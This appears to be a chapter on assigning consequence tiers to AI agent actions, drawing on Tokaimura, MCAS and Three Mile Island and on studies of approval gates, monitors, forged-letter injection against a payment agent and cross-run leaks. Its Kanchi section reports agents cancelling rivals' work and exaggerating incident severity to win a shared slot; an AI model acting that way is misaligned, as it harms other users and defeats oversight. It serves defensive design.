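A company that makes four $2 million payments a year can send each one straight to the finance director for approval with almost no trouble. If it makes forty a day, it will want the agent's help, and it will need to have shown that its checks catch nearly every bad payment before the money leaves.

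## When the consequence estimate is wrong

An action placed in a low tier by mistake never reaches the clerk or the classifier, however good they are. A class can be wrong in three ways. The people who assigned it may have misjudged the harm from the start. They may have judged it correctly for a system that has since changed. Or they may not have enough information to judge it, for example because a command runs a script that nobody has read. Official inquiries have documented the first two errors in detail, and recent experiments with coding agents have measured the third.

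### An accident that the licence ruled out

On 30 September 1999, three workers at a uranium plant in the Japanese village of Tokaimura were preparing fuel for an experimental reactor. The uranium was enriched to 18.8 percent, whereas they usually handled uranium at 3 to 5 percent. The approved procedure limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms. According to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), the workers dissolved the uranium in a steel bucket and poured about seven batches, totaling 16.6 kilograms, into one tank. The tank was not shaped to prevent criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. The reaction started at about 10:35 a.m. and went on for some 20 hours, and two of the three workers later died.

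The plant's licensing reviewers had found "no possibility" of a criticality accident from malfunctions or other failures. The NRC (2000) reviewed the accident and found that this conclusion relied heavily on administrative controls, meaning the reviewers assumed that workers would follow the rules about how much uranium went where. They let a safeguard lower the plant's consequence class, even though the plant held enough enriched uranium for a chain reaction if the safeguard failed.

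The low classification then removed the checks that might have exposed the mistake. The plant wasn't required to have a criticality alarm, and the national plan for nuclear disasters didn't cover the plant. The regulator hadn't inspected it since 1992. In 1997, after a fire and explosion at another nuclear facility nearby, the regulator again decided that inspections were unnecessary because the plant had reported no incidents, which was poor evidence of safety when nobody was inspecting it. The operator, JCO, had developed its own unapproved procedure to save time, and its spokesmen later told the press that the company hadn't submitted it because the regulator would have rejected it.

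The class also slowed the response. Officials took a long time to start emergency measures because, in the Nuclear Safety Commission's words, an accident of this kind "was not believed to occur". JCO didn't tell the fire station that the accident was nuclear. Several workers at a nearby lumber yard weren't told to leave until about 3 p.m.

A correct class might not have kept the workers from using the bucket. JCO had recently laid off about a third of its staff, and two of the three workers had never run this process. But a higher class would have brought inspectors and an alarm. In the United States, a plant that processes more than a critical mass of material must have criticality controls, however rarely it runs the process. The NRC concluded from this and similar rules that its programme needed no changes. It was judging its own work, but a rule based on the quantity of uranium seems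 much harder to get wrong than one based on whether people will follow a procedure.

A company could make the same mistake with a monthly report that its payment agent sends to outside auditors. It might put the report in a low tier because the agent's instructions say to leave out bank account numbers. If the agent then ignores the instructions, nobody will notice, because nobody reads low-tier reports.

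### Recalled medical devices

One accident is weak evidence of how often a class is wrong. The record for US medical devices is larger, but people often misread it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires premarket approval for most of the riskiest devices, usually with clinical evidence. Most other devices that need review go through a lighter route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. This route usually doesn't require clinical trials.

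In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009, all of devices the FDA had judged capable of causing serious harm or death. Eighty of the devices, or 71 percent, had come through 510(k), and 21 had received premarket approval. The researchers concluded that many of the devices should have had the stricter review.

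The 71 percent figure doesn't account for how many devices each route handles. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through 510(k) and gives original premarket approval to a few dozen. Over five years that is about 15,000 clearances and perhaps 200 approvals, so there was about one recall for every 190 clearances on the lighter route and one for every 10 approvals on the stricter one. The comparison is crude because many recalled devices had entered the market years earlier. But *Using Recall Data to Assess the 510(k) Process* (2010), by the law professor Ralph Hall, found a similar rate for the lighter route, with less than 0.5 percent of submissions leading to a recall of the most serious kind.

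In a later study, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (2021), Jonathan Dubin and colleagues followed devices from the year they entered the market. About 11 percent of those cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017 had a recall of some kind, compared with 27 percent of those with premarket approval. Devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, so their higher recall rate doesn't make the lighter 510(k) route safer. It may mean that the FDA mostly sorts devices correctly.

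A recall doesn't prove that the class was wrong, either. Hall found that most of the serious recalls came from problems that arose after the device reached the market, such as manufacturing faults, which a stricter premarket review wouldn't have caught. To measure misclassification properly, someone would have to check, for each recalled device, whether the stricter review would have found the defect.

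Kushal Kadakia and colleagues (2023) studied 510(k) devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious kind of recall. These devices were about six times as likely to have such a recall as devices whose predicates had not had one. Some of that difference may reflect the type of device, since an infusion pump is riskier than a thermometer whatever its predicate. Still, classifying new things by their resemblance to old ones can repeat an old mistake. A company uses a similar method if it gives a new tool the class of the tool it replaces.

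### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing also relied on resemblance when it developed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing described MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as an extension of an existing system. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft quotes a warning from a 2013 internal email that if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact".

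MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in unusual manoeuvres. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. After the 2016 change made MCAS more powerful, pilots tried the new version in a simulator and Boeing kept the class, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. But the simulation only moved the stabilizer. It didn't include the failure that later set off MCAS, a faulty sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. That failure also makes the control column shake and triggers airspeed and altitude warnings,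 so real pilots would have to recognize the stabilizer problem among several alarms.

The class depended on how fast pilots would counter the failure. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, while a failure that takes at least ten seconds to counter can count as catastrophic. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing mentioned this in internal documents for years but never told the FAA.

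Regulators accept major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. The loss of any single part also shouldn't cause a catastrophic failure. Because MCAS was classed only as major, Boeing could let it depend on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

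Boeing also never updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the wider role of MCAS, the House Transportation Committee reports. It did not share its revised hazard assessment outside the company, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. An international panel found that as MCAS gained authority, Boeing's design assumptions "were not adequately reviewed, updated, or validated" (quoted in *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet*, Claims Journal, 2019).

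Boeing disputes part of this account, saying that it told the FAA about the expanded design many times and that FAA staff watched the design operate in test flights. The two versions are partly compatible. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) describes how the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change while some of its key certification engineers didn't.

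The certification process itself allowed much of this. Boeing and the FAA followed the established process and still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to the summary of the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*. For an updated version of an old aircraft, the process concentrated on the parts that had changed. The international panel thought this worked for separate changes but missed their cumulative effect and how they interacted with the crew.

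The ten-second reaction came more than three years before Boeing increased MCAS's power, so the software's class was doubtful from early on and did not simply become outdated. The increase in power made an existing error much more dangerous and gave Boeing an obvious occasion to correct it. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use two sensors and wrote a new integrated safety assessment, which an expert board accepted (FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022)).

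A company could repeat this by raising its payment agent's limit from $600 to $2,500 and testing the change only with ordinary invoices. The clerk would probably catch an odd payment on a quiet day, but the company should test whether the clerk still catches one when the bank's website is down and three suppliers are on the phone.

### When the command doesn't reveal its effect

Even careful people with an up-to-date consequence class can be wrong about a particular call, because the same command can do different things. Programmers often use the command `make clean` to remove files that a program can regenerate, but a project file called a Makefile determines what it deletes. It may delete a folder of temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

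Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use this example to introduce Caper, an approval system for coding agents that they published in October 2026. Caper runs a command before deciding whether to allow it:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records what the command does, but holds back the output from the agent.
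3. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted network connections, output, and any reading of passwords or other protected data.
4. A separate AI model compares the report with the user's task and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

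The condensed report matters because most of a raw record is irrelevant detail. In one set of tests, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record.

In one case, a user asked for a database migration with a command that also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, backed up the database and ran only that script.

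Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 tasks in which the tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking that version is always a mistake.

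| System | What it judges | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | Text, mainly by fixed rules | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | Text | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Text | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
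| YoloFS | Effects, which the agent reviews afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | Effects, before they become final | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | Effects, before they become final | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Qwen3Guard blocked no safe twins because it blocked nothing on that benchmark. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an agent and a classifier from other companies, so Anthropic's own models might do better or worse. However, they used the same models for Caper inside Claude Code, so the comparison between those two rows is fair.

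The most informative test changed only the information given to Caper's approving model. When the model received the conversation and the command but no effects, 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8 percent of their safe twins because it had no way to tell the two apart. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9 percent but left false blocks at 61.8 percent. With the observed effects, harm was 7.8 percent and false blocks fell to 1.0 percent (one twin out of 102). Running the command mainly helped Caper avoid blocking harmless commands.

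Observing an action's effects doesn't make up for poor judgement. A weaker approving model blocked far fewer safe twins once it could see the effects (4.9 percent instead of 53.9), but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent. Caper also reduced safe task completion on SABER. The agent safely completed 48.6 percent of tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4 percent without any approval, and it declined or paused more often.

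Caper's most important limit is that restoring a snapshot restores only the workspace. If a command has already sent a password to a stranger, Caper can't undo that. This is probably why YoloFS, which lets the agent undo changes, did slightly worse on SABER than no approval at all. Caper avoids the problem by cutting off the network and reporting each attempted connection, but then it can't show what the outside system would have done. It also checks only one run, and malicious code could behave well in the test and badly later. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper.

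In accounts payable, this method suits a script that edits the supplier database. The company could run the script on a snapshot of the database and learn that it would change 900 records when the task called for one. It can't do the same with an instant transfer, because a payment can't be fully tested without making it. The company would have to judge the transfer by the amount and payee, which are visible in the call.

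Sometimes the information is missing from the user's request. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to clean up old items without saying clearly which ones. It missed 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17 percent for real overeager actions. Ji and colleagues warn that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because they purposely put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Some of the missed actions also belonged to a tier that auto mode doesn't review. The result suggests that a gate's miss rate can vary greatly with the kind of request, though 81 percent isn't an estimate of ordinary performance. A company whose managers write "deal with the old invoices" shouldn't rely on a miss rate measured with precise instructions.

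### Four calls a day

Small classification errors add up when an agent makes many calls. Suppose a company's agents make $N = 10{,}000$ calls a day, and a share $r = 0.8$ percent are irreversible, the proportion Anthropic found in its sample of customers' calls. If the company puts a share $m = 5$ percent of those in too low a class, the number that go through without review is

$$N \times r \times m = 10{,}000 \times 0.008 \times 0.05 = 4$$

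That is about 1,000 in a year of 250 working days. Most of these actions will be fine, since an irreversible payment is usually correct. If 1 in 100 is harmful, the company will have about ten unreviewed accidents a year.

The 5 percent is an assumption, and it may be optimistic. When Sufi reviewed 148 ratings of agent tools for the study with Waghmare, 67 of them (45 percent) went up. Many of those changes wouldn't have turned a reviewed call into an unreviewed one, but 5 percent still looks like a fairly good result for a first attempt by comparison.

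Calls put in too high a class far outnumber those put in too low a class, because nearly all calls are reversible. If the company also puts 5 percent of its 9,920 reversible calls in too high a class, reviewers will get 496 unnecessary requests a day along with 76 necessary ones. At four minutes each, the reviews will take almost five clerks instead of one, and 87 percent of the requests will be unnecessary.

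The obvious response to the four missed calls is to class everything as high. That would take 83 clerks, and it would probably catch less. Let $c_{\text{few}}$ be the share of harmful calls that reviewers catch when they see only the top tier, and $c_{\text{all}}$ the share they catch when they see everything. Reviewing everything is better only if

$$c_{\text{all}} > (1-m)\,c_{\text{few}}$$

If the company misclassifies 5 percent of its irreversible calls ($m$ = 5 percent), reviewing every call is better only if the reviewers' catch rate falls by less than 5 percent as a result. In Anthropic's test of approval fatigue, the catch rate fell by roughly 70 percent over a long session. With a drop that large, reviewing everything would be better only if the company misclassified more than about 70 percent of its irreversible calls.

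This comparison assumes that the misclassified calls are no worse than the others. They could easily be worse, because people are most likely to misjudge an action they have never seen before. If the four missed calls account for half of the expected losses, $m$ should be 50 percent rather than 5. Even then, a drop of 70 percent would make reviewing everything the worse option.

Because fatigue doesn't affect a program, the company could have one review every call and send only the doubtful ones to a person. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, that would mean about 40 false alarms a day. Such screening seems the best use of the program, as long as nobody treats its approval as proof that an action belongs in a low consequence class.

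### Which remedies work for which error

The simplest remedy for missing information is for the company to put anything it doesn't understand in a high class until someone has examined it, as US nuclear operators do with equipment that their risk models don't cover well. The drawback is that information is often missing. More than half of the MCP tools in one random sample had no labels at all, so a company that relied on labels would have to start by reviewing most of its agent's calls. Caper's text-only approver, which had no further check to resolve uncertain cases, blocked 63 of 102 harmless commands. A cautious default should come with an easy test that can lower the class, and snapshots provide one for actions that stay inside the company's own systems.

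Refusing to give credit for safeguards would have prevented the error at Tokaimura. But a strict refusal would make aviation unworkable, because almost any failure of the flight controls is catastrophic if the pilots do nothing. A reasonable compromise is to credit only a response that people have demonstrated under the conditions the real failure would create, including the other alarms it would set off. Boeing's simulator tests wouldn't have met that standard. For the payment agent, the company could count the clerk's review only after the clerk had caught forged invoices planted on busy days.

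Neither remedy helps when a sound class goes out of date. For that, the company needs a list of changes that trigger a new classification:

| Trigger | Example in accounts payable |
|---|---|
| The agent gains authority | Its payment limit rises from $600 to $2,500 |
| It gains a tool or a data source | It can now read the payroll |
| The code behind a tool changes | A vendor updates the script that exports supplier records |
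| The model changes | The vendor replaces the model with a more capable one |
| Something unexpected happens | The agent pays an invoice twice and the supplier points it out |

A program can detect the first four automatically, which matters because people who want a change have a reason to call it minor. The FAA's experience suggests that letting the developer decide how much to disclose is risky. The inspector general later judged the FAA's process inadequate for new systems on updated aircraft (The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*).

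The company should also measure changes cumulatively from the last full review. If it reviewed only individual increases of more than 25 percent in the payment limit, four successive increases of 20 percent would raise the limit from $1,000 to $2,074 without a review.

Sensitivity tests can reveal when a class depends on a shaky assumption. The nuclear industry's version assumes that all low-significance equipment gets worse at once. For a single class, the company can change one assumption at a time and see whether the class changes. MCAS would have failed this test, because its class went from major to catastrophic when the assumed pilot reaction time rose from four seconds to ten. Boeing had already seen a pilot take that long. The test takes almost no effort, but it works only for assumptions that someone has written down.

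*Aletheia* (2026) tests whether an agent needs a permission at all. It runs a coding task twice, once with every permission requested in the project's rules and once with one of them removed. If the agent still produces correct work, the permission was unnecessary for that task. The method doesn't measure how much harm the permission could do, but if the company can remove the permission without losing anything, it no longer has to estimate that harm correctly.

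Incident feedback eventually reveals errors that the other remedies miss, though sometimes too late. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft had the same sensor fault and the same repeated nose-down commands. They switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The captain reported the warning messages to an engineer, but the aircraft flew again the next day and crashed. A near miss like this gives a company evidence that a consequence class is wrong without the harm of an accident, so a clerk who stops a strange payment should report it even if no money left the account.

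Nobody reviews the low-tier calls, however, so the company can't wait for reports of errors there and has to sample. If 4 of the 9,924 low-tier calls each day are irreversible and clerks check 100 at random, they will find one about every 25 working days. By then, about 100 will have gone through. Clerks should find them sooner if they first check calls that use new tools, recently changed scripts or unusually large amounts, because those calls were classified on the least evidence.

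## When consequences cross tiers

Clerks who sample low-tier calls look for actions assigned to the wrong class. But an action can be classed correctly on its own and still start a chain of events that ends in a much higher class. Nuclear engineers have had to take this seriously since 1979, when a fault in ordinary equipment led to the worst accident at a US commercial reactor.

### Three Mile Island

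The main feedwater pumps at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania were in what the NRC calls the secondary, non-nuclear section. They sent water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 the pumps stopped, and the accident went roughly as follows:

1. Workers had been trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. Water probably got into an air line that controlled some valves, the valves closed, and the pumps shut down.
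2. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to control it.
3. The relief valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed.
4. Backup feedwater pumps started, but someone had left their valves shut after maintenance. No water got through for eight minutes.
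5. Emergency pumps began to refill the reactor's cooling system. An instrument suggested that the system was too full, so the operators cut the flow.
6. Nobody blocked the leak for more than two hours. The core overheated, and about half of it melted.

Very little radioactivity left the site. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, and its report (1979) criticized the NRC for dividing equipment into only two groups, "safety-related" and everything else. Most of the strict requirements didn't apply to the second group, even though it could affect safety. The commission wanted equipment ranked by significance instead.

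The feedwater pumps probably didn't belong in a top class. The plant's designers expected them to stop now and then, and the reactor shut down correctly when they did. The relief valve is a better example of a harmful label. As Kemeny later told it, the valve wasn't classed as safety-related because a second valve behind it could block a leak, and the second valve wasn't because the relief valve was in front of it. As a result, neither got the scrutiny given to safety-related equipment. The NRC didn't create a class for equipment that is significant but not safety-related until its 2004 rule on risk-informed categories.

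CNSC, ONR and NRC describe how an AI system could start a similar chain. It analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends skipping some of the work. The AI never touches the reactor, so its direct effect on safety looks minimal. But a turbine with less maintenance may shut down unexpectedly more often, the reactor then shuts down too, and each shutdown places another demand on the reactor's protection system. The frequency of accidents depends on both:

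$$F_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{demand}} \times q$$

Suppose the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000 ($q = 10^{-4}$) and the turbine causes one shutdown a year ($f_{\text{demand}} = 1$). If the AI's advice raises that to three shutdowns a year, the accident frequency triples from one to three per 10,000 years, even though nobody has changed the protection system. The people who certified that system relied on a demand rate that the turbine department controls.

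### What engineers must prove before they class things separately

The NRC had begun to study such chains in 1978, as issue A-17. It sorted the hidden links between systems into three kinds. Systems can share something they need, such as power or compressed air. They can be close enough for a fire or flood in one to reach the other. Or misleading information from one system can cause an operator to do the wrong thing to another. The accident at Three Mile Island involved the first kind, through an air line, and the third, through a control-room light.

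An operator could rule out such links completely only by proving that no unrecognized dependency exists, and nobody knows how to prove that for a whole plant. When the NRC closed the issue in 1989, it relied mostly on existing reviews and alerted operators to particular problems, such as flooding from pipes inside the plant, rather than ordering every plant to search comprehensively.

Narrower rules work better because someone can check them. The NRC's earthquake rules let ordinary equipment stop working in an earthquake, provided it doesn't fall on or otherwise disable equipment the plant needs to shut down safely. The operator can bolt the ordinary item down, move it, put a barrier in the way or show that the impact would do no harm. A company could apply the same test to a meeting scheduler that runs on the same computer as its payment program. The scheduler may crash often, provided the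 company can show that a crash wouldn't disable the payment program.

The Department of Energy lets a contractor categorize parts of a nuclear facility separately if the building keeps their material apart and no single severe event could cause a harmful interaction between them. The waste store with caesium and strontium is in category 3 only because it holds both, so each material would fall below category 3 in a separate segment. If one fire could spread through both rooms, the contractor has to count the materials together. Similarly, a company that gives two agents separate $90,000 accounts can treat the accounts as separate risks only if one stolen password wouldn't open both.

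The car industry's ISO 26262 has the most explicit rule. Developers may keep parts with different safety levels in one system if they can show "freedom from interference", meaning that a failure in one part can't spread to another and violate a safety requirement there. For software, this includes showing that a part can't overwrite another part's memory, use up its processing time or pass it bad information. Unless they can show this, every part has to meet the highest level in the system.

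Ordinary operating systems can do a good deal to keep one agent from overwriting another's memory or using up its processing time. The information an AI agent receives is harder to control. A conventional program that expects a number can reject anything else, but an agent reads free text, and a sentence in an email can change what it does next.

### An edit that stops being reversible

The payment agent may edit a supplier's bank details without approval because a clerk can restore them. But the next payment uses the account number that the edit left behind. Suppose a forger writes to say that a supplier has changed banks:

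| Monday | What happens | Tier | What the company can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent reads the forged letter | R0 | Nothing has changed |
| 9:01 | It replaces the account number and adds a note to the clerk's list | R1 | Everything |
| 14:00 | A genuine $12,000 invoice arrives, and the agent prepares a payment | R1 | Everything |
| 14:20 | The clerk checks the supplier, the order and the amount, all of which are genuine, and approves an instant transfer | R3 | Nothing, unless the recipient returns the money |
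| 17:00 | The clerk reads the list of changes and restores the old account number | – | The record, but not the payment |

Every action was in a defensible tier, and the clerk reviewed the one that mattered. The edit was reversible for a little over five hours. It belongs in a low tier only if

$$T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{restore}} < T_{\text{payment}}$$

where $T_{\text{notice}}$ is the time before someone notices a bad edit, $T_{\text{restore}}$ the time they need to correct it, and $T_{\text{payment}}$ the time until money goes to the new account. The company can't count on the first of these, since the clerk may be ill on Monday. It can control the last one by having the bank refuse payments to a changed account until a clerk has phoned the supplier, using the number on the signed contract. The condition then holds however slow the clerk is.

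Smaller payments would not get even a brief look from a clerk, because the agent may pay up to $2,000 a day to approved accounts on its own. If the account numbers on the approved list come from the supplier record, the list now includes the forger's account, and the agent would send these payments there. The one-day hold on them helps only if someone checks them before it ends.

### Keeping untrusted data away from payments

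Computer security has had rules for this kind of problem since 1977, when Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation published *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. Biba gave every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which reflects how far people can trust it. If $I(s)$ is the level of a program $s$ and $I(o)$ the level of some data $o$, the strict rules are:

$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } I(o) \geq I(s) \qquad\qquad s \text{ may write } o \text{ only if } I(s) \geq I(o)$$

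A trusted program can't take in untrusted data, and an untrusted program can't change trusted data. Biba also described a looser version in which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trusted thing it has read:

$$I(s) \leftarrow \min\{I(s), I(o)\}$$

Suppose email from outsiders is rated low-integrity and the supplier database high-integrity. The agent starts at high and drops to low when it reads the forged letter. If it tries to change the account number, the database rejects the change, however convincing the letter was, because the rule depends on where the information came from and not on anyone's judgement of it.

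Every invoice also comes from an outsider, so under these rules the agent could never pay anyone. The company needs a controlled way to promote data to a higher integrity level. The clerk's phone call could do this for account numbers. For routine invoices, the agent could pass only an order number to a conventional program, which looks up the amount and the account in the trusted database and makes the payment. A forger could still influence which order gets paid and when, so the program also has to check that the goods have arrived and that nobody has paid for them yet. A high integrity level doesn't guarantee that data is correct. If the clerk mistypes the account number after the phone call, the system will still treat the wrong number as high-integrity.

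A related technique, taint tracking, labels individual values and follows them through a program. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines its limits for keeping private information in, rather than keeping bad information out. Blocking every output that contains a labelled value stops direct copying, with some false alarms, but misses cases in which labelled information affects a decision without being copied. A monitor can catch those by tracking decisions too, but then it rejects nearly every disclosure after the agent has read something private. Similarly, a forged email might persuade an agent making a payment to choose the wrong one of two genuine accounts, and the account number would carry no label from the email.

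### Many small chances and one shared cause

The remaining risk of a single low-tier action may be tiny, but agents take a great many of them. If each of $n$ actions independently has a chance $p$ of causing severe harm, the chance of at least one such outcome is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 10,000 actions and a 1 in 100,000 chance for each, this comes to about 9.5 percent. A company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day would face that risk every day and should expect about 25 severe outcomes in a working year. To keep the yearly chance at 1 percent, it would need a rate of about one in 250 million calls. As with aviation's targets, direct testing couldn't confirm that rate, because it would take roughly 300 years of the company's calls without a severe outcome.

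The company could instead set an overall budget, as aircraft regulators do. It would decide how much it can accept losing each year across the whole low tier, then lower the limits on each action as the number of actions grows.

The formula assumes that failures are independent. If they come in batches of 100, the chance of a failure on a given day drops to about 0.1 percent, but when one happens, the company gets 100 at once. Engineers usually handle this dependence with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975 for backup systems in nuclear plants. $\beta$ is the share of failures with a common cause, as in the calculation for two checks on forged invoices. The model assumes that such a cause disables every similar component at once.

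Suppose a company runs 20 payment agents on one AI model, each with its own $90,000 account. On any day, each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling for a new kind of forgery and losing everything in its account. The loss of one account is negligible on the US military's severity scale. All 20 together hold $1.8 million, and the loss of that much is critical, two categories higher. If the agents failed independently, the chance of this would be too small to matter. With a shared cause, the daily chance is $\beta p$:

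| Share of failures with a common cause ($\beta$) | Chance of losing all 20 accounts in a 250-day year |
|---|---|
| 0 | Practically zero |
| 0.1 | About 1 in 400 |
| 0.8 | About 1 in 50 |

Engineers commonly use values of $\beta$ up to about 0.1 for hardware. A higher value seems likely for agents that run the same model with the same instructions, because a letter that fools one will probably fool the rest, and a forger who succeeds once will send it again. The $\beta$ model is crude, since a real common cause might affect only 12 of the 20 agents, but it explains why adding a twenty-first agent as a backup would barely help.

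CNSC, ONR and NRC give the same warning about an AI system that several reactors use. They expect the traditional defences of redundancy, separation and diversity (using components that work in different ways) to remain useful. A second AI model from another developer would add some diversity, but a conventional program that compares account numbers would probably add more.

The shared component can also be a platform. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees build agents on one internal platform. Hsu and colleagues point out that if such a platform has a compromised tool or a template that grants too much access, every agent will have the fault, but it won't appear in the assessment of any single agent. They propose a separate assessment for the platform, which sets a ceiling on what any agent built on it can do. If the platform breaks its ceiling even once, the assessments of all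 the agents that rely on it become invalid. This is inconvenient, but it assigns the high consequence class to the component that can cause the large loss.

### Combinations that no single agent may carry out

A company might forbid any single agent to make a whole payment, and instead let one retrieve supplier details, another draft the transfer and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues note that the three together can still move funds. They propose recording the class of the combined action, identifying the points where something can stop the chain, and testing the whole system. Accountants also split payments between people, but they rely on each person to refuse if something looks odd, a check that is missing when agents simply pass on what they receive.

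A gate that keeps a record of earlier actions can detect some combinations. Pandey and colleagues ran a live agent 60 times, and in 22 runs its individually permitted actions together exceeded the limits of the user's consent. A guard that checked only whether each action served the user's task made no measurable difference, but one that accounted for the combination eliminated the problem.

Other combinations can't be detected from any single run. In Pandey and colleagues' main example, a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free but may not reveal why the user is busy. The user might have the same free slots in two different weeks, with a routine meeting on Tuesday in one and a confidential job interview at that time in the other. If the assistant offers different slots because of the interview, it has leaked information, even though each message looks proper. Pandey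 and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation of this kind, because each run complies when considered alone, so flagging it would be a false alarm.

None of the six guardrail products surveyed compares runs. Nine AI models that reviewed the actions one by one approved nearly all of them, but the same models detected the problem when given both runs together. Under the theorem, a company has two options. It can accept false alarms, for example by sending every outgoing message to a clerk once the agent has read something confidential. Or it can test the agent beforehand on pairs of cases that differ only in a confidential detail, such as a note that the company plans to drop a supplier. Because agents behave somewhat randomly, the company would need many pairs to distinguish a leak from random variation.

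Agents can also interfere with one another while staying inside their permissions. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, set up two agents to prepare separate software releases on shared computers. Each agent's job was to handle its own release, but its permissions also let it cancel the other's work. Kanchi varied whether the agents' scores were competitive, whether the menu of suggested actions listed cancelling the rival's work, and whether the menu stated how cancelling would affect the rival. The cancellation tool was always available. The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

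| Score depends on | Interference listed | Effect stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the rival | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the rival | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Agents interfered only when the menu listed the option, although all of them had permission throughout. A menu change, which most companies would treat as a low-tier edit, raised one model's interference rate from zero to 100 percent. Kanchi designed the test to be tempting, with one agent starting behind and able to see that it would lose, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents would behave in ordinary offices. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of 100 runs, though no condition had more than 20 runs per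 model. When they explained themselves, they mostly mentioned harm or fairness, and much less often that the work belonged to someone else.

Kanchi then tested a program that refuses any action on another agent's work, using agents that handled security incidents and competed for one shared slot. Without the program, Sonnet 4.5 agents made their rival miss a deadline in 15 of 40 runs, and DeepSeek agents did so in 14. With it, neither model's agents caused a missed deadline. But an agent could still take the slot by exaggerating the severity of an incident, which the program allows if the incident is the agent's own. When an AI reviewer replaced the program, an agent did this in one run, and its rival missed its deadline.

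If two payment agents share the day's cash and one marks its own invoices as urgent, the other's supplier may go unpaid and stop delivering. A rule about who owns which record won't stop this, so the company would have to base urgency on the contract's due date instead of the agent's label.

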